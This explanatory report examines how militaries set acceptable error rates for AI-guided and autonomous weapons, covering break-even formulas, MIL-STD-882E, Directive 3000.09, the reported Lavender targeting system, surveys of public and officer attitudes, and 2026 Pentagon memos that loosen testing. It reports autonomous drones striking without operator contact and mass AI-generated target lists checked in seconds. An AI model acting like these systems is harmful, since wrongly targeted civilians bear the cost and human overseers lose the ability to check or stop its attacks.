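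Holding commanders responsible for mistakes can be useful because it gives them a reason to demand more reviewers and better images. It works only if they have the power to get these or to slow the attacks down. The tactical director had not set the training or chosen the automatic mode's design, so punishing that officer would have done little to prevent another shootdown.

Hawley does not want a person involved in every decision. Against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, operators who insisted on approving each shot would be overwhelmed, and some missiles would get through. If commanders have cleared the airspace, few friendly aircraft are likely to be mistaken for missiles, so the human check would prevent few mistakes. Choosing buildings to bomb from a list prepared weeks ahead is close to the opposite case. Buildings don't move, so another half-hour of checking usually does little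 harm.

An army can find out which side is right about a particular headquarters by measuring its reviewers' miss rate. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. A headquarters could mix known wrong targets into the recommendations during an exercise run at a realistic pace, without telling the reviewers which ones are wrong. If the reviewers miss around 30 percent, 300 planted errors are enough to measure the rate to within about 5 percentage points. To keep errors at 2 percent, the exercise would need 15,000 recommendations, which the ten people in the earlier example could check in just over five days at five minutes each.

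## How the acceptable error rate is set

An army that has measured its recogniser's errors and its reviewers' miss rate knows roughly how many wrong attacks will remain. More testing can't settle whether that number is low enough, because that also depends on how bad a wrong attack is and what the army gains by accepting the risk.

### Rules from civilian safety

Civil aviation uses fixed targets, such as its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours, about a tenth of which were caused by faults in aircraft systems. They assumed that an airliner has around 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided the rate of one system-caused accident per ten million hours equally among them. With a fixed target, developers know what they have to achieve before they start, and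 an official in a hurry can't easily relax it. But a fixed target doesn't account for benefits, so it can keep out a component that would prevent more deaths than it causes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

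British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case about a mine, this has meant that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a $200 thermal camera would cut a drone's false engagements from 6 to 4 per 1,000 launches. Fitting it to 1,000 drones would cost $200,000 and prevent two false engagements, or $100,000 each, and an army would struggle to call that disproportionate. If a $20,000 sensor would then cut the rate from 4 to 3.9, each false engagement prevented would cost $200 million, and the army could reasonably refuse. The rule gives developers a continuing duty to improve, but on its own it would allow a very dangerous weapon that nobody knew how to make safer. British safety regulators therefore also set an upper limit, above which they normally treat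 a risk as intolerable whatever the benefit.

### The break-even calculation

The remaining approach is to weigh expected gain against expected harm. A guided drone is worth using in place of a manual one if the extra hits are worth more than the extra false engagements cost. The largest acceptable rise in false engagements per launch is

break-even rise = (gain in hit rate × value of a hit) / cost of a false engagement.

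Suppose guidance raises a drone's hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, and the army judges that one false engagement does as much harm as 100 hits do good. The added hits then outweigh the added false engagements if guidance raises the false engagement rate by less than 0.60 / 100, or 0.6 percentage points. If manual drones never make false engagements, about 500 guided launches without one would show with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three, that the rate is below this limit. If manual drones make them on 0.2 percent of launches, the limit for guided drones is 0.8 percent, but the army would also have to measure the manual rate.

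The table repeats the calculation for other costs. The last column uses a gain of 35 points, about what guidance offers over highly skilled pilots.

| Cost of one false engagement, in hits | Break-even rise (gain of 60 points) | Clean launches needed | Clean launches needed (gain of 35 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 50 | 86 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 500 | 860 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 5,000 | 8,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 50,000 | 86,000 |

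The choice of which pilots to compare with changes the acceptable error rate by a factor of less than two. But if two officials disagree about whether one false engagement offsets 10 hits or 10,000, their acceptable rates will differ by a factor of 1,000, and they can't find out who is right by running a trial.

Using a single figure for the harm of a false engagement also hides very different outcomes. Suppose that of 100 false engagements, 90 strike abandoned vehicles, each doing harm equal to the benefit of 5 hits. Another 9 kill one or two civilians each, with harm equal to 200 hits, and one strikes a crowded bus, with harm equal to 5,000. The average harm is about 73 hits, and the bus accounts for 50 of them. The acceptable error rate therefore depends mostly on the worst outcome, which testers are least likely to see.

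The value of a hit changes too. Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Under the formula, a country that values each hit ten times as highly will tolerate ten times as many false engagements. That may be a sensible judgement in a war for survival, but the harm from the additional errors falls on people like those in the bus.

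The formula also assumes that the army launches as many drones as before. In the earlier invented example, guided drones made 2.5 false engagements per 100 launches, against 0.85 for manual ones. That rise is almost three times the 0.6 percent limit, so the guided drones fail the rule. But they made fewer false engagements per target hit, so an army that must destroy 100 particular vehicles would do better with guidance, however much harm each false engagement does.

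The comparison leaves out the option of not attacking. If one false engagement cancels out the value of 100 hits, a drone that hits 75 percent of the time is worth launching only if it makes fewer than 0.75 false engagements per 100 launches. Neither drone in the example is below the limit for its hit rate.

The rules can easily give different results for the same weapon. A drone that makes a false engagement on 0.5 percent of launches passes the break-even test if one false engagement is counted as offsetting 100 hits. It fails a fixed limit of 1 in 1,000, and it fails the human standard if pilots flying by hand make false engagements on 0.2 percent of launches. If a $200 camera would halve its errors, the drone probably isn't as safe as is reasonably practicable either.

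### What the average hides

The formula uses a false engagement rate, but testers can only estimate a range for it. After 100 launches with no false engagements, the observed rate is zero, below the 0.6 percent limit, but the upper confidence bound is about 3 percent, five times the limit.

Someone who only wanted to maximise expected value would use the average of the possible rates. If every rate was equally likely before testing, that average falls to 0.6 percent after about 165 clean launches, a third of the 500 needed to bring the upper bound that low. Delay also has a downside, and recent Pentagon memos describe it as a risk in its own right. Koopman and Wagner similarly propose fielding self-driving cars early and learning from feedback.

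The upper bound on the error rate is still the better choice for a weapon whose mistakes are hard to observe, because the army can't count on feedback on them when the video link often fails. No evidence supports the assumption that every error rate was equally likely before testing. Developers also tend to put forward the version that did best in testing, and some of those versions were lucky.

The same caution applies to the gain. In the earlier trial, 15 of 20 guided launches hit, compared with 3 of 20 manual launches. The measured gain is 60 percentage points, but the true gain could be from about 30 to 77. An official who used the low end would halve the break-even rise to 0.3 percent and need about 1,000 clean launches.

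Even an accurate average error rate does not measure how errors cluster. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical one. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all of their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Eight human navigators would have been very unlikely to fail at the same moment.

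Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a night and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false engagement. If the errors are independent, the army makes about one a night, and more than five on only about one night in 1,700. Suppose instead that the drones share a flaw that some unusual condition triggers on one night in 1,000, making all of them attack the wrong target. The average is still one a night, but the army sees nothing wrong for years and then makes 1,000 false engagements at once. Hitting 1,000 wrong targets in one night may also do far more than 1,000 times the harm of hitting one, for instance if they belong to an ally.

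Scharre therefore looks at what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's armament, its reach, the speed of its attacks and how long people take to intervene. A drone that carries several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out, while a single-use drone can make only one mistaken attack. For a fleet, the army has to add up the damage potential of every copy operating at the same time.

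An army can reduce this risk without improving the recogniser. If it launches 50 drones and checks what they hit before sending the next 50, a shared flaw will produce at most 50 false engagements. This takes time and works only if someone can see the results.

Unintended escalation is harder to account for when setting an acceptable error rate. Foreign Policy (2018) compares the danger to a flash crash, in which stock prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have no similar safeguard, so automated weapons could turn an incident into a war before anyone stopped them.

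Suppose an army judges that drawing a neighbouring country into the war would be as bad as losing a million hits, and that each launch near the border has a one in a million chance of doing so. The expected harm is then one hit per launch, which is more than the gain of 0.6. The army would need about five million launches without an incident to show that the risk was below break-even. Both the severity and the probability are guesses here, as they would be in practice.

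People can use a big enough imagined disaster to rule out any weapon or to justify one. An official could excuse almost any number of mistaken shots by arguing that a slow missile defence might let a nuclear warhead through. Limits on use seem a better way to handle such risks than including them in the calculation. For example, an army could forbid launches without a human decision within 20 kilometres of a neutral border.

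### What the law of armed conflict adds

A favourable sum does not make an attack lawful. The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, and the clearest statement of them is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. (The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties.)

- Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.
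- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

None of these duties sets an acceptable error rate, and they apply to each attack separately. A commander who has good reason to think that a particular lorry is carrying refugees cannot attack it on the grounds that the last 100 strikes were correct.

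Proportionality, like the break-even calculation, weighs harm against advantage, but it covers only incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, such as harm to people living near a command post. Choosing a civilian as the target is a failure of distinction, and usually of precaution too, and no military advantage makes it acceptable. The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time, so a false engagement is not automatically a violation. That does not automatically make it lawful to plan for a set percentage of false engagements.

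The duty to take precautions resembles the rule about reasonably practicable risk reduction. If a second drone could confirm a target in two minutes without endangering anyone, a commander who skips the check may be breaking the law even if the recogniser is wrong only once in 1,000 attacks. A recogniser that is wrong once in 20 attacks might be lawful to use if there is no time to check and almost no chance of civilians nearby. Scharre could therefore assume that some autonomous weapons were already lawful in limited situations, such as attacks on military vehicles or undersea operations with no civilians present.

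According to UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled drones had attacked a Russian-held area near Bakhmut two years earlier without any connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators who flew over afterwards found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. The legality of such an attack depends mainly on whether anyone but soldiers could have been in the area, and much less on the recogniser's error rate. Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. States are still negotiating rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and no binding treaty deals specifically with them.

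Test results still matter legally, because they affect how much doubt a commander should have. A commander who knows that the recogniser picks the wrong vehicle one time in five in fog has reason to doubt every target it picks then. The law sets no numerical limit on that doubt. The US legal review before a weapon is fielded doesn't set one either, since it determines whether the weapon could be used lawfully, according to Wood and Hamilton (2026) in *Winning by the Rules*. A drone that is unsafe in towns could pass because it could be used lawfully at sea.

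The law also does not cover some harms that a commander cares about. It does not generally prohibit accidentally attacking one's own troops, so an army has to account for friendly fire in its own rules.

### Lavender

The best-known report of an army accepting a fixed error rate concerns Israel's war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine learning program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their communication patterns. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

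About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the program's lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch cases where Lavender had marked the wrong man, for example because a militant had given his phone to his son. Another source said that "mistakes were treated statistically".

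The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. By its account, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and officers assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary comparing the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. It also says the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

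The two sides seem to agree on the rule but disagree about whether officers followed it. The IDF's directives require a separate check of each target, so a 20-second check of whether the target is male would breach them.

If the officers' account is right, the sample was large enough to measure the average. Finding 90 percent of 300 checked targets correct puts the error rate between about 7 and 14 percent. The sample's weakness was its coverage. One officer said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings, and lowering the threshold would normally raise the share of mistakes above the measured 10 percent. The measure of correctness was also doubtful. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data loosely counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, so a person whom the checkers called "affiliated" could still have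 been a civilian.

An error rate of 10 percent means nine correct targets for every wrong one. By the break-even calculation, an army that accepts this rate and would otherwise not attack is judging that nine correct hits outweigh the death of one wrongly marked person. This calculation leaves out the people killed beside the target. According to two of the sources, the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, who was often at home with his family. The IDF denies making such assessments by category. If the allowance existed, it could have led to many more civilian deaths than Lavender's misidentifications.

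### Arguments about the human baseline

One senior officer defended Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Woods (2022), in the University of Colorado's law review, argues more generally that people accept enormous risks from other people and almost none from machines, so they often choose a worse human over a better machine, including in the military. If crews attack the wrong target 5 times in 1,000 and software does so 3 times, rejecting the software for its mistakes results in two more mistakes per 1,000 attacks.

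The comparison needs a human error rate, though, and armies rarely have one for false engagements. As with hit rates, the result also depends on which people the software is compared with, and an organisation that wants to field its software has an incentive to choose the weakest performers.

Software also changes the number of attacks. Before the war, according to +972 Magazine, Israel's list of people it could target in their homes contained a few dozen senior commanders, and staff investigated each one at length. When the list grows to 37,000 names, the same error rate leads to far more people being wrongly targeted.

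Machines and people also fail on different cases, which is a good reason to combine them. Scharre cites image classifiers that identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence, a mistake no person would make. If software with a competent reviewer makes 1 mistake in 1,000, software alone is a poor choice if it makes 3, even though the crews make 5. The legal duty to take feasible precautions also supports combining them. Matching human performance is a reasonable minimum for a learned component, but it isn't enough when the army could do better at modest cost.

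Some opponents reject the comparison. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, so letting an algorithm kill someone treats the victim as a data point and violates human dignity even if the target is correct. Defenders reply that the victim may not care whether a person or a program made the choice, and that soldiers often fall short of that understanding too. Accuracy cannot settle the dignity argument, but surveys can measure how much weight people give it.

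### What the public and officers accept

For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a United Nations-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander could send a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Some, chosen at random, were also told how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents.

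When people had no information about errors, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Telling them that the two drones were equally risky raised support to about 13 percent, and telling them that the autonomous drone was modestly safer raised it to about 61 percent. Telling them that it was much safer raised support to about 66 percent, but the increase from 61 percent was not statistically significant.

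Many people seem to have assumed that autonomous drones make more mistakes. In a separate sample, 300 Americans guessed, on average, that the risk of misidentification was 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone, so error rates don't explain all of the aversion.

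Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference. People with stronger concerns about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many still chose it when it was even modestly safer. In a third sample of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone and being killed by the other, although 41 percent thought killing by a computer program was less ethical.

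The jump between equal and modestly lower risk suggests that people treat human performance as a threshold to pass. Someone using the break-even calculation would have cared much more about the further drop in errors. But respondents were answering an online questionnaire with no consequences, and the researchers suggest that the results might differ in other countries or among soldiers.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues have since run a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three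 countries.

Officers also care about accuracy, but less strongly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer rated their trust in nine hypothetical AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Trust was also higher when AI collected intelligence (0.68) or protected troops (0.66) than when it carried out strikes. The survey measured trust, so it doesn't show what share of officers would approve a system.

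*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's summary of the work for the Modern War Institute, quotes a comment from one officer who wanted accuracy above 95 percent for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. If "accuracy" means the share of strikes on correct targets, this officer would accept almost one wrong strike in 20, which is stricter than the reported Lavender rate but far looser than the 0.6 percent in the worked example. Another officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Nearly 500 cadets who took the survey a month later were more willing than the officers to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission.

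The broadest recent survey did not mention error rates. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The least popular in every country was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for this system, but belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support about four times as strongly.

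If people accept autonomous weapons once they hear that the weapons make fewer mistakes, the accuracy of that claim matters a great deal. Participants in the 2022 experiment read that data from previous operations had established each drone's error rate. Armies have not published such data for any real autonomous drone, and a few hundred test launches would be too few to distinguish a modestly safer drone from a modestly more dangerous one.

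## Military approval rules and who accepts the risk

American officials approve a new weapon through several separate procedures, none of which sets a maximum rate of false engagements. Two versions of a small strike drone, with the same airframe and the same learned recogniser, show how the procedures differ. With the guided drone, an operator picks a vehicle and the recogniser steers the drone into it. The searching drone flies to an area and picks a vehicle itself. Both need a safety assessment, testing and a legal review, but the searching drone also needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

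### The hazard matrix

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers list everything about a weapon that could cause an accident and rate each hazard by how bad the result could be and how likely it is. A death or a loss of $10 million is catastrophic. A permanent partial disability, three people in hospital or a loss of $1 million is critical. An injury that causes someone to miss a working day is marginal, and anything less is negligible. The table gives the risk level for each combination of severity and likelihood, with the standard's example probabilities of the accident happening during the life of one item.

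| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

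The risk level decides who may accept the risk. Only the service's acquisition executive, the official in charge of what the Army, Navy or Air Force buys, can accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, can accept a serious one, and the manager of the individual programme can accept a medium or low one. A representative of the units that will use the weapon must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. (The Pentagon began turning programme executive officers into "portfolio acquisition executives" in late 2025, so the titles are changing.)

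A false engagement can kill someone, so it is rated catastrophic, and its probability is counted per launch because a strike drone is launched only once. If the drone kills the wrong person once in 500 launches, the risk is high. At once in 5,000 it is serious, and only below once in a million is it medium, the level a programme manager could accept. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is serious rather than high takes about 3,000 launches without a false engagement, and showing that it is medium takes 3 million. After 300 such launches, the upper bound is still about 1 in 100, which is high. If officials went by the upper confidence bound, almost every armed drone with a learned recogniser would need the acquisition executive's signature. Officials don't have to use that bound, because engineers may rate a probability in words, such as "remote", when they lack data.

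How engineers describe a hazard can also change the rank of the official who must accept the risk. Suppose a drone makes 5 false engagements per 1,000 launches, and nine in ten of them hit abandoned vehicles. Only 0.5 launches per 1,000 then cause deaths, which lowers the risk from high to serious. The lower rating is fair if the nine-in-ten figure is right, but that figure depends on where the army flies. The rating also depends on whether engineers assess one drone or the whole fleet. A death once in 10,000 launches is remote for one drone, but an army that launches 10,000 a month should expect about one death a month. The standard describes an "occasional" hazard in a fleet as one that will occur several times, so the same drone is high-risk when judged as part of the fleet.

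The matrix leaves out benefits. A drone that misses an enemy lorry hasn't caused an accident, so the officials who sign weigh the military gain separately and usually informally. The same officials are also responsible for delivering the weapon. The user's representative can object on behalf of the troops, but nobody who signs in this chain represents the civilians who might be hit.

### Software that nobody can stop

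Because engineers have no historical failure data for a new program, MIL-STD-882E has them rate how much control the software has over something dangerous instead of how likely it is to fail. The top category covers software that can cause an accident with no chance for anyone to intervene. If such software could kill someone, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they leave any of this unfinished, they must record the software's contribution to the risk as high.

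A guided drone that has lost its radio link fits the top category, since nobody can call it off. Its engineers can't complete the code analysis in any useful sense, because no reviewer can interpret the recogniser's learned weights. On a strict reading of the standard, the drone is high-risk however well it does in tests. A more lenient assessor might accept records of the training data in place of the code analysis. The standard predates the spread of learned recognisers in weapons and doesn't settle whether that is acceptable.

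The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk, starting with designing the hazard out, followed by engineered safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying on procedures and training alone. A run-time monitor ranks above an instruction to check each target carefully, because the monitor is an engineered device and the instruction is a procedure. A programme whose only safeguard against a catastrophic or critical hazard is the operator's judgement therefore goes against the standard's advice.

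### What testers measure

Testing comes in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check the weapon against its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions, often against other troops playing the enemy, while testers who don't work for the programme record how it performs. Federal law bars the largest programmes from full production until operational testing is complete. A director of operational test and evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, reports the results to Congress and the defence secretary. Purchases of drones that cost a few hundred dollars each are usually far too small for that law to apply. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) fills part of this gap by requiring both stages for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it.

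The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) gives testers specific advice but sets no thresholds for passing. It treats software that follows written rules as "just software", to be tested by the usual methods. For a learned component, testers should examine the dataset, then the trained model, then the whole system. They should also join the project while developers are still choosing the data and writing the requirements. "Recognises tanks reliably" is too vague to test. A testable requirement would be to find 90 percent of tanks at 500 metres, by day, over farmland, with a separate requirement for false engagements.

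The guidebook also calls for testing how people and machines behave together, as well as accuracy. It names emergent behaviour, which appears only when parts interact, as when ten drones all choose the same lorry, and calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on the software as much as it deserves. Testers need to count acceptances of right and wrong advice separately, because the overall acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose the software makes 200 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A crew that accepts nine in ten at random would seem perfectly calibrated, since the software is right nine times in ten, but it would stop only 2 of the 20 errors and reject 18 good recommendations.

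The guidebook's first edition leaves the testing of generative AI, such as chatbots, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A's dogfights, and the Pentagon's leaders ordered the rapid deployment of generative models eleven months after the guidebook appeared.

### Who needs senior approval

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the searching drone before formal development. The same officials review it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check its limits on time and area, and that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that testing was realistic and that engineers can reprogram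 the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

Directive 3000.09 exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select objects, not people, as targets
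- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on deployment, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

The guided drone belongs to the first group, so no senior official has to review it. The review requirement depends on who picks the target, not on how the software was made. A searching drone that homes in on radar signals by written rules therefore needs the three signatures, while a guided drone with a poor learned recogniser does not. There is a good reason for this: an operator's choice limits possible mistakes to whatever is near the chosen vehicle, although in a column of mixed traffic that may include many other vehicles.

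Supervised air defence gets a similar exemption because a missile may arrive before even one official can consider it. Patriot would appear to qualify when it defends a base under an operator who can stop it, but its crews were supervising it when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, probably falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems.

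Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also be unclear. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as "any tank". Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected. The answer determines whether the swarm needed senior review before launch.

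The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules or the legal review.

### When the software changes

A fielded weapon must be retested when its makers change it. Testers check that the change hasn't weakened any critical safety feature, using automated tools and simulation wherever they can. If the change adds a new operating state, such as a mode in which a drone circles and waits, they test that state too. If it alters how the weapon moves between states, they may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system.

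These rules suit software whose behaviour changes when someone adds a mode. A retrained recogniser can leave every mode and transition unchanged and still start mistaking ambulances for lorries. The general requirement to retest still applies, but the more demanding triggers may never be met. If safety testers check only the boundary, the arming sequence and the self-destruct, a new recogniser could pass without anyone counting its false engagements.

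An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not specify how large a difference counts as substantial. A manufacturer that retrains the weapon every week could argue that each version differs only slightly from the last, even though after a year the weapon may differ greatly from the one the three officials approved. Comparing each version with the approved one, on a fixed set of scenes plus recent ones, would close that loophole.

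The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly retrain the software on new data and correct bad behaviour in time to matter. Fast correction improves safety when the enemy has just found a decoy that works, but it leaves less time to test the correction.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to become "AI-first". His strategy memo, issued under the Pentagon's new name (Department of War, 2026), was one of three that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, a term AI researchers use for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the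 blockers to eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring rules. He also ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and made meeting that deadline a primary criterion for buying models.

The 30-day rule can reasonably be defended on safety grounds. If each new model makes fewer mistakes than the last, a force that tests a new one for six months spends those months using a worse one. This argument holds for a model that summarises reports, because a reader can notice a bad summary and the harm is small. It is weaker for a component that helps choose targets, because a model that is better on average can be worse in the few cases where mistakes kill people, and only testing on those cases would reveal this. MIL-STD-882E has officials judge each hazard separately, whereas Hegseth's sentence applies one judgment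 to every use.

The memo also changes what officials get credit for. The AI office must report monthly on how quickly the flagship projects deploy, and it ranks a wider set of projects by "speed and impact". Future funding depends mainly on measured usage and effect on the mission. Error rates are not among the measures Hegseth listed, though an office could count them under effect on the mission. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face budget reviews.

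A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Most of the approval process isn't:

| Requirement | Basis | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before full production, largest programmes only | Federal law | Congress |
| Testing of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon |
| Senior review | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, for urgent need |
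| Sign-off by rank under MIL-STD-882E | Pentagon policy | The Pentagon |
| Legal review | Pentagon directives | The Pentagon, though the law of war still binds |

Hegseth didn't write whether the board could waive the senior review, which the directive leaves to the deputy secretary.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has a different explanation for slow weapons programmes. It compared the Pentagon's testing policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly by involving testers from the start and testing in small rounds. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2025) found that the policies covering most of the Pentagon's weapons spending largely lacked these practices. Programmes blame delays on problems found in testing, but those problems already existed, and skipping the tests would leave them in weapons sent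 to the front. The Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. All 13 were still open in March 2026, with policy revisions planned between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

### An update that has not appeared

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security still called the update pending in late July, and no new version appeared to be public by early December. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon did not announce its revised targeting doctrine in April, so it could have changed the directive quietly as well.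 The directive's 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

Under the memorandum, an update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must fit a policy with four parts: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Under assurance, they are to test rigorously and ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An official could cite either part to support or oppose almost any test.

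The memorandum defines robustness in an unusually demanding way, as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Nobody can demonstrate this for a recogniser in general. The most useful reading is probably that the drone should break off safely when it meets something strange, which testers could check.

Trump also ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit by early October standard methods for testing national security AI, and asked for plans that include an AI test range if Congress funds one. The same memorandum cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its attached guidance, which had told agencies to assess the risks of high-impact AI and test it in realistic conditions before use. A replacement policy was due in September.

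### Counting delay as a risk

Hegseth went further with weapons that shoot down or jam drones, after a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases. He issued a memo on the subject in late September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for his counter-drone task force, who said that it would not put up with slow bureaucracy while the threat was moving so quickly. The department's press release, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets out the main rules:

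- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk.
- They should reuse earlier approvals, test data and safety measures when they decide comparable cases.
- They should grant interim or conditional approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk.
- An official who refuses a request must write down the reason and send it to the task force.
- If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, whoever made the request notifies the secretary's office.
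- Lawyers should generally finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

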